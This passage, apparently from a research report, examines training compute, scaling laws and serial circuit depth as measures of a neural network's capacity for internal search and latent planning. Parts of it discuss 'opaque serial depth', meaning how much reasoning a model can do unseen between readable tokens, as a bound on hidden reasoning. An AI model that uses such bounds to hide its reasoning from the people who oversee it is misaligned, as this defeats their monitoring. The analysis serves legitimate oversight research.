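For example, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, about 12 per cent less than the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

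The formula 6ND leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, this work equals all the other computation when the text's length in tokens reaches 12 times the network's width d, or 7,680 tokens for a transformer with d = 640. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) criticizes 6ND for not distinguishing designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length from designs whose compute grows with its square.

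### Dividing the budget between weights and data

With C fixed, doubling the number of weights halves the number of training tokens. The table shows the loss that the loss law predicts, with the constants that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, for four combinations of weights and tokens that each use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 2.45 |
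| 200 million | 5 billion | 2.42 |
| 400 million | 2.5 billion | 2.43 |
| 800 million | 1.25 billion | 2.46 |

The compute-optimal allocation is the split with the lowest loss, here somewhere between 200 and 400 million weights. Minimizing the loss law for a given C shows how the best split changes with the budget:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

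Because α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to a half, so a tenfold larger budget calls for about 3.2 times as many weights and tokens alike. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the weights and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

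Chinchilla, the model trained to test the new rule, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter of the weights and nearly the same training compute. Its ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per weight.

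The best ratio of data to weights is also uncertain at very large compute budgets. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing weights and data together lowers the loss by more than the scaling law's separate terms for each predict. Allowing for this changed the predicted best ratio by up to a factor of 100 at the largest budgets.

### Where the formula breaks down

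Looped networks cost more than 6ND to train, just as they cost more than 2N operations per token to run.

The formula also fails for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, because the model must first produce those attempts. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally long answers to a problem and trains on the best one. Writing them takes 16 × 2N operations for each token of the chosen answer, and training on that token takes 6N, so the total is 38N instead of 6N.

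AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself with a tree search. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that training the network on that move took 10¹¹ FLOP, so more than 99 per cent of the program's training compute went into searching. For language models, the paper estimates that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its initial training, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later stage.

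### A measure of effort

Training compute (C) measures the effort spent on finding a program. A programmer may take a week or a year to write the same route planner, but the planner will compare the same number of routes either way. Likewise, training a network for twice as long doubles C without changing the number of weights, the number of layers or the length of the forward pass. Experiments can therefore easily vary C separately from the other measures.

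Training compute corresponds in biology to evolution plus lifetime learning, which together are a poor guide to brain size. Ravens and crocodiles have equally long evolutionary histories, but a raven has far more neurons for its size and plans much better. Lifetime learning does vary between species, but a longer childhood is not the same as a larger brain.

Two reports for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, tried to quantify the comparison in 2020. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) worked mainly from the brain's mechanisms and found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match human performance with the right software. He warned that training a system takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152, for instance, uses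 about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors" then estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Each anchor is a different guess at that amount. The table follows a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The "horizon" is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped, measured by how long a person would take to absorb it.

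| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | A network with the brain's running cost, up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | The same running cost, up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
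| Network, long horizon | The same running cost, up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors are based on the computation that produced a brain, and they differ by a factor of ten trillion. The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor is also sensitive to its assumptions. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives only 10²⁴ FLOP. Google used more than that to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and PaLM did not come close to an adult's abilities.

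Cotra also assumed that machine learning was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422* on the Astral Codex Ten blog, objects that most of these comparisons would have given about the same figure twenty years earlier or later, regardless of the learning algorithms in use at the time.

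The forecast's main weakness was that it underestimated progress in algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the same blog, credits Cotra with predicting the growth in computing power fairly well. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. At that rate, one operation in 2025 achieved as much as about 240 operations in 2020. A value of C is therefore hard to interpret without a date or an algorithm, and it is unclear which date would apply to a brain.

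### The case for training compute

Some people nevertheless regard C as a better analogue of brain size than parameter count, because it predicts ability better. A small network trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly, so on this view ability depends on how thoroughly training has explored the possible circuits. The loss law supports this view. In the example above, an eightfold range of N at the same C changes the predicted loss by only about 0.04, whereas ten times the compute, divided well, lowers it by about 0.22. The European Union's AI Act also uses C, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

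Training compute is probably the better predictor of general ability, at least among models of the same period and design. But Chinchilla and Gopher differed clearly in ability despite using nearly the same amount of it. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average scores across many tasks better than scores on any one task. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute.

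Even if training compute predicted ability perfectly, it would not necessarily measure capacity for search, because the same amount of compute may have produced better heuristics, a search procedure or a mix of the two.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game's difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

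Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and he saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On each board size, each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, searching a tree of 64 nodes (positions considered) for each move. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and those games fixed the top of the rating scale.

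For each amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot had reached. On every board, ratings stayed near random play at first, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95 per cent of games against the weaker player. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Performance rose smoothly, without the jumps that Jones had thought key insights might produce. The best snapshots at different budgets could come from networks of different sizes, so the 500 points combine the benefits of longer training and larger networks.

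A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of its games. Jones notes that the result would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. He suggests that training may give each player a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute. In that toy model, ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points, somewhat less than the 500 he measured. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that C measures how long training has searched for a good program.

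Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less computation during the game to reach the same rating, down to a minimum of one node. If T is the computation used during play, then for a fixed rating

$$T \propto C^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx C^{-1.18}$$

For example, if a network trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP needs to search 450 nodes per move to reach a certain rating, a network of the same size would need about 30 nodes with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training and 2 with 10¹⁷. Training beyond that could reduce the search by almost nothing.

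This exchange favours training when measured in ratios, but the extra training uses far more compute than it saves on any one move. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 weights can play perfectly on this board, using about 500,000 FLOP per position. Searching 30 nodes instead of 450 would then save about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, while the extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The savings would equal the extra training compute only after some 43 million moves, or more than a million games. Jones explains that a search during play has to deal with only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

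AlphaZero's training method shows how training compute can replace some of the search done at inference time. At each step, tree search improves on the network's first choice of move, and training adjusts the network to choose the improved move without searching. The next search starts from these better choices and improves on them in turn, so the network's first choices come to reflect the results of many earlier searches.

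The tree search in these experiments is a separate program that Jones wrote, so the exchange rate measures how well a trained network can substitute for an external search, not whether the network searches internally. A network that needs only 2 nodes instead of 450 may have learned to compare lines of play within its forward pass, or just to recognize good moves. Jones measured ratings and did not examine the activations, so his results fit both explanations.

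### The same exchange in language models

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied a related trade-off in language models. Their models make several independent attempts at a question and succeed if any attempt is right. They fitted scaling laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights. One of these adds a term to the loss law for the number of attempts, k:

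$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + G\,k^{-\gamma}$$

G and γ are fitted constants, and γ here is unrelated to playing strength. Making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

Under fixed budgets for training and use, the best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and were trained for much longer. On simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million weights succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time, while the best model chosen by Chinchilla's rule, which had 901 million weights, succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time. Both had the same training compute, but the budget for use allowed the small model 27 attempts and the large model one. The scoring favours the small model because it doesn't require picking out the right answer from the 27, which a user would have to do.

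These results do not give an exchange rate like the one for Hex, because Roberts and colleagues fixed the training and inference budgets separately. Their formula also implies a different kind of exchange, in which extra attempts can make up for only a limited amount of missing training because they shrink only the last term. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a separate scorer picks the best of several answers. Generating more answers was a better use of compute than more training when the scorer was good and the task easy, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. In both studies, the answer is selected outside the network.

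### Does more training favour internal search?

More training could make a network more likely to learn internal search, because gradient descent has longer to find it. This argument assumes that the network has enough capacity and time to run a search, that the tasks vary too much for stored answers to cover them, and that search is harder to find than heuristics. Under these assumptions, a network that would learn heuristics in a short training run might learn to search in a longer one.

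This effect has a limit in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. With 100 kinds of situation, and with x bits of search still requiring x² bits of training, 1,000 bits of training produce only about 32 bits of search. The best amount of search is 50 bits, which requires 2,500 bits of training, and further training adds no search.

The opposite argument is that more training makes search unnecessary because the network can store more answers. This requires that similar situations recur, that the network has room for the answers, and that using a stored answer is quicker than searching and just as accurate. Small board games come close to meeting these conditions, which may be why the AlphaZero agents that Neumann and Gros trained seemed to rely on stored evaluations.

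Whether more training compute favours storing answers or searching for them depends largely on how fast the number of possible situations grows. In a maze, each additional fork doubles the number of possible exits. Ten times the training compute, split equally between model size and data, provides 3.2 times as many weights and examples, so a table of answers could cover fewer than two additional forks. Long and varied problems therefore favour search, unless some simple heuristic also solves them. But training can favour search only if the network has time to carry it out, and longer training adds no layers. Even heavily trained language models have failed to discover deep latent planning in some experiments.

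## Serial depth

Serial depth measures the length of a chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Extra parallel capacity lets a system check more routes at once, but it cannot shorten this chain. A chess player follows such a chain when considering a move, then the reply, then the answer to that reply. A network that searched this way would need a minimum depth, regardless of how many weights it had or how long it had trained.

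### From layers to circuits

The number of layers is only a rough measure of depth, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. For example, most networks rescale their activations between other operations, and an engineer could count each rescaling as a layer or ignore it. An attention layer also performs more sequential steps than a layer that only multiplies and adds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these difficulties by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much time and hardware different problems require.

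A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations called gates. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, a gate either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a simple function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can run at the same time, so depth is the time the computation would take if every gate had its own processor.

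Even addition has depth, because each gate takes only two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, which leave four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take only ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. As its last step, each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

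- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces negative results (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces negative results (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

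The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the depth only to 11, while increasing the number of weights from 24 to 80. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise the depth to 13 with 40 weights.

Nine is an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. If all the weights into the output happened to be zero, for instance, the output would be constant and need no steps at all. The formal definition therefore takes the shallowest circuit available:

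$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here f is the function that the network computes, C is any circuit that computes it, and P is a path through that circuit. The number of gates in C must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of the circuit that the network's code describes.

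Opaque serial depth is the serial depth available between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model these points are the tokens, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, no matter how much it writes. Deciding which points are readable takes judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a permissive rule that counts written reasoning as readable if the model first learned to use the tokens in it by imitating human text, code or images, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow.

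### The depth of Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. This is roughly what we would expect if designers make networks wider and deeper in proportion, because the number of weights then grows with the cube of the depth, so 27 times the weights would give three times the depth. Longer text adds very little depth. The bound for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text's length adds eight steps.

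Much of this depth comes from rescaling numbers to keep them in a convenient range, which takes up 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer of the 1B model. A search might use some of these steps, but a rescaling step probably contributes less to a plan than a step that compares two options.

The figures also depend on how one counts. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote gives 5,728 for the 1B model, 28 per cent more than the calculation by hand, because it misses some ways of merging operations. Redwood Research lets a gate apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and offers this rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

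$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{text length} \rceil + 17\right)$$

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or about 2,000, less than half the other bound.

The same difficulty affected the hundred-step rule for brains, where the choice of unit can reverse the comparison. Half a second of thought allows about 100 neural steps, more than the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. But a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses combines all its inputs in one step, which would take a circuit 12 to 16 steps if the neuron did nothing more than an artificial unit does. This gives a half-second human decision a depth of at most 1,600 circuit steps, far below the bound for even the smallest Gemma model.

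Mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth for their size, because their experts run in parallel and add weights without adding steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, the mixture-of-experts design has only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. That difference alone explains about two thirds of the gap, and the design is also narrower. A fairer test would add experts to a network and change nothing else.

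Redwood Research found that serial depth has increased little among openly released models in recent years, and that none of those that reason in text had a depth above 17,000 by its measure. It also found that depth correlates strongly with the number of layers across these models, with some exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth per layer. Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in the measure, because the extra steps come from long chains of operations that take very little compute.

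### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists usually ask how the depth needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A fixed-depth network has the same number of layers however long the input is, though the layers may become wider. An ordinary transformer has fixed depth because it processes a ten-word question and a ten-thousand-word one through the same layers.

The simplest class of fixed-depth circuits is AC0. Its circuits have a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates. Unlike the gates in the Gemma calculation, an AND or OR gate here can take any number of inputs in one step. Given a list of all 1,024 routes through the ten-fork maze, such a circuit can determine in two steps whether any route is open. One AND gate per route checks that every door along it is open, and a single OR gate combines the results. The circuit stays two steps deep as forks are added,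 but each extra fork doubles the number of AND gates.

AC0 circuits are bad at counting. To tell whether more than half of their inputs are 1, they need a number of gates that grows exponentially with a power of the input length. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind outright and are still strengthening them. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes a paper by OpenAI that broke a barrier for depth-three circuits set by a result four decades earlier.

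TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. This makes the class well suited to describing neural networks, whose units add up weighted inputs and respond to the total. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that transformers and several other designs can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, a width that grows polynomially with the input, and numbers of fixed precision. Writing out reasoning or repeating layers takes a model beyond this limit.

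### Problems that resist shortcuts

Many calculations that look sequential have a parallel shortcut. For example, a thousand numbers can be added in ten parallel rounds. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions a much more general example. A large class of circuits built only from additions and multiplications can be rearranged so that their depth grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million numbers, that is about 400 steps, times some constant.

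Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in the class TC, which means that circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the input size. They call all other problems inherently serial. Researchers widely believe that some of these are in P, the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in polynomial time.

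The best candidates for inherently serial problems are the P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P to speed up with parallel hardware. If any one of them had a parallel shortcut, every problem in P would have one. The standard example is working out the output of a given circuit for a given input. Each gate is easy to evaluate once the earlier gates have been evaluated, but there is no obvious way to skip ahead. Another example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Predicting a cell in the thousandth row seems to require working through most of what happened in the 999 rows before it.

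The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, holds that many important tasks are of this kind. They argue that adding parallel computation is not enough for reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, and that further progress requires more sequential steps. They point out that researchers often report a model's size or compute as a single number, which hides the difference between width and depth.

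The argument combines proofs with a conjecture. Researchers have proved the limits on AC0, that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC0 under the stated assumptions, and that many problems are P-complete. But no one has proved that P contains any inherently serial problems, and Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that it does. A weaker assumption, that some problem in P lies outside TC0, would be enough to show that one forward pass cannot solve P-complete problems of every size, but it is also unproved. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

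A process can also take many steps without gaining much serial power. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is in TC0, the whole process can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. This is because the output approaches its final distribution quickly, so a fixed number of steps comes close enough, and a fixed number of fixed-depth passes has a fixed total depth. The theorem requires a well-trained network and an output whose complexity does not grow with the problem. Before counting steps towards depth, one should therefore check whether later steps depend on long chains of earlier ones.

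### Searching a graph by doubling

A network can use parallel computation to find a long route through a maze in fewer sequential steps than the route contains. The maze forms a graph, a set of places with connections between them. If the network knows which places lie within one step of each other, it can combine this information with itself to find which lie within two steps, then combine that result with itself to find which lie within four, and so on. Seven rounds of doubling cover routes of up to 128 steps.

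Ma and Sojoudi turn this idea into a theorem about transformers in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Their transformer explores a graph by writing down one move at a time. Before each move, it checks which neighbouring places lie close enough to the target, and moves to one of them if it can. The first layer records where each connection starts and ends, and the second collects the places one step away. Each further layer except the last doubles the distance, and the last layer picks the move. A transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, therefore has a look-ahead of

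$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

This gives a look-ahead of 5 steps with five layers and 129 steps with ten. The ten-fork maze needs only seven layers, which look ahead 17 steps, and a twenty-fork maze needs eight.

The transformer needs fewer layers, but its width grows in proportion to the number of places because it has to keep track of each one. A ten-fork maze has 2,047 places, counting the start and every branch, while a twenty-fork maze has about 2.1 million. The longer maze requires only one more layer, but every layer has to be about a thousand times as wide, with roughly a million times as many weights. Even the simplest version of the design, with only two layers and no extra look-ahead, uses four numbers per place. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, it could handle a graph of about 1,300 places.

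This transformer comes close to performing an internal search, since it compares possible moves by where they could lead. But it does not list whole routes, and it tests only whether the target is within range, so it may choose a longer route than necessary. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find them for a two-layer version under simplified conditions, but they do not prove this for deeper versions. Unlike most language models, the deeper design also lets every token use information from later tokens.

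The same paper proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a one-layer transformer needs much more capacity (heads × width × bits per number) than a two-layer one to follow connections in a dense graph. Suppose that a prompt lists the graph's connections and then names a place, and the transformer has to say where the connection from that place leads. The start and end of each connection are separate tokens. With one layer, the token for an end carries no information about its start, so the transformer has to gather information about all the ends at once. With two layers, the first can copy each start into the token for its end, and the second can then look up the right end. For dense graphs with n places, the capacity of a single layer must grow at least as fast as n², while two layers can carry out the whole step-by-step search with a capacity that grows as n log n.

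### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Doubling is believed to fail for some planning problems in which actions have uncertain results. A standard model of these problems is the Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action at each step, chance determines the next state, and the agent collects rewards along the way. Planning means finding the choices with the highest expected total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth and polynomial size can solve this problem in general.

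The combination of choice and chance makes the problem hard. If every action has a certain outcome, doubling works because a planner can join the best route to each halfway point with the best route onwards. If outcomes are uncertain but the agent follows a fixed rule, doubling also works, because two tables of one-step probabilities combine into a table of two-step probabilities. When the agent has to choose and cannot be sure of the result, the best action now depends on how good each possible next state is, which depends on the best action there. The usual method works backwards from the end, one step at a time. A planner could instead prepare a separate answer for every combination of later choices, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

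Liu and colleagues add a theorem about acting as well as planning. They construct decision processes in which even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, given their assumption about P. In small board games, training removed the need for depth by working out the policy in advance, but under the same assumption it cannot always do so. Liu and colleagues note that a system can use width instead, by guessing complete sequences of events and checking every step of each guess at the same time. With two equally likely outcomes per step, it would need about a thousand guesses to find a particular sequence of ten steps, and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

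### Depth against width in experiments

In language models, the shape of a network has a surprisingly small effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with similar numbers of weights and found that one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. At a loss of 2.45, 3 per cent is about 0.07, which is most of the improvement from doubling the number of weights in the earlier example, but small for eight times as many layers.

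Depth mattered more in chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues. Networks with eight layers solved far more puzzles than equally large networks with two, but adding more layers helped little.

The largest effects of depth come from experiments with simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents, without demonstrations, to move to a given place or push an object to a target. One network, the actor, chose the actions, while another, the critic, learned which actions tended to lead to which later states. Most earlier work in this area had used networks with two to five layers. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers and a width of 256 beat every 4-layer network tested, including one with a width of 2,048. Because the number of weights in a hidden layer grows with the square of its width, the deeper network had about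 a thirtieth as many hidden-layer weights as the 2,048-wide network and used correspondingly less arithmetic.

They then increased the number of layers at a constant width, which also increases the number of weights. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 on long mazes and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with 64 layers still collapsed, but one with 256 learned to vault the wall. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although they kept the actor at 512 layers because deeper actors became unstable early in training.

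Some of the tests come closer to planning. In one maze, a wall forced the agent to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer critic ignored the wall and rated positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, whereas the 64-layer critic gave high ratings along the route around it. In another maze, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on journeys of up to 3 units and tested them on journeys of up to 6, so the agents had to combine parts of familiar journeys. Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

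These agents may not have been searching. The critic rates an action by computing one set of numbers for the current state and action and another for the goal, then measuring the distance between them. A deeper network could do this better just by storing a more accurate map of the maze. The actor learns from the critic's ratings during training and chooses each action in a single pass. Both networks could rely entirely on learned heuristics, and Wang and colleagues did not look inside them for candidate routes.

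The benefit of depth also depended on the data and the training method. A deeper agent explores more, so it collects better data to learn from. To separate this effect from the ability to learn from given data, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect data for both a deep network and a shallow one. The deep network learned much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth helped little or not at all when networks learned from a fixed dataset, where 4-layer networks often did best, or when they used several other popular training methods. The results therefore show that depth can be worth far more than width in some settings, but they don't establish that this is true in general.

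### Why loss and planning may respond differently

One likely reason for the contrast is that loss averages over many tokens, most of which require only a short chain of steps. Suppose a problem needs twenty dependent steps and each layer can do one. A ten-layer network can do only half the steps and may output nothing useful, even if it is made wider. At twenty layers, it can suddenly solve the problem. If different tokens in a text need chains of different lengths, these jumps happen at different depths, and averaging them produces a smooth curve. A task that always requires a long chain would show a single jump, much like those Wang and colleagues saw, although better exploration may also have contributed to theirs.

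Shallow networks can also achieve a low loss by learning heuristics for common cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why many systems do badly on unfamiliar inputs, since a shallow network would need exponentially many weights and examples to cover an inherently serial problem in full. If so, depth should matter most when a test differs from the training data, as in the longer journeys through the maze. An experimenter could check this by training language models of equal size but different depth to the same loss, then giving them mazes with increasingly long routes. If depth matters for planning, the deeper models should solve mazes with longer routes than the shallower ones can.

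Extra layers can also fail to help because very deep networks are hard to train. Errors have to travel back through every layer, and with many layers the resulting corrections can become erratic. To train their deepest networks, Wang and colleagues needed repeated rescaling and shortcut connections that carry information past groups of layers. Earlier researchers who found no benefit from extra layers may have been limited by their training methods.

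### Width as a substitute for depth

A shallow network can still plan well if it is wide enough to search many routes at once. The two-step maze circuit and the doubling transformer both work this way, and Leela Chess Zero seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel. For mazes and other problems with a shortcut, width is likely to limit a network long before depth does.

Even so, width cannot completely replace depth. The doubling transformer still needs more layers for longer routes, though only a few more. For planning under uncertainty, the known ways of avoiding extra steps require exponentially more width. Depth therefore limits following long chains of uncertain consequences more than it limits comparing many short plans.

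### Available steps and useful steps

A bound on depth is the same for a trained network and for one with the same design and random weights. It limits how many serial steps are available for a search, but a network with enough layers to search may still rely on heuristics. In the chess network Leela, a heuristic in the late layers sometimes even overrode a better move.

An upper bound can still rule out some methods. If a search method needs 20,000 sequential steps, Gemma 3 27B cannot carry it out in one pass, though it might reach the same answers by a shallower method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that the theoretical minimum can be very different from what practical systems do. A low bound therefore gives some reassurance about hidden reasoning, while a high one only leaves the possibility open. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out how much of the available serial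 depth they use in one pass.

### Real problems have a fixed size

The theorems about fixed-depth networks concern problems that grow indefinitely, and real problems may never be large enough for the theorems to matter. A network with 62 layers can follow Rule 110 for 50 rows by computing one row per layer. It can go further if each layer uses a stored table to jump several rows. The state of a cell k rows later depends on 2k + 1 cells, so the table needs 2^(2k+1) entries. Jumping five rows takes about 2,000 entries, which a network can easily store. Reaching row 1,000 in 62 layers means jumping 17 rows at a time, which takes about 34 billion entries, more than Gemma 3 27B has weights. A cleverer method might need fewer, but the example shows how a depth limit that is mild at 50 rows can become severe at 1,000.

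Planning under uncertainty is similar. If each layer can look one step further ahead, a 62-layer network could plan thirty steps ahead in a small enough world, and the complexity results do not rule this out. Those results also concern the hardest cases. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to the best answer to be useful.

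## Planning within one forward pass as models grow

Larger language models solve harder problems, but most current ones write out their reasoning before answering. To find out whether size has deepened latent planning, which a model does in its activations without writing down any steps, researchers have to test models without letting them write out their reasoning.

A model can fail such a test for three reasons. Its architecture may have too few layers or too little width for the procedure. The model may not have learned the procedure in training, even though suitable weights exist. It may also have learned the procedure but be able to carry it out only part of the way. The architecture is rarely the obstacle for short routes, since *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a construction in which each additional layer doubles the distance a transformer can check before a move. Most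 of the evidence therefore concerns what models learn in training.

### A maze without shortcuts

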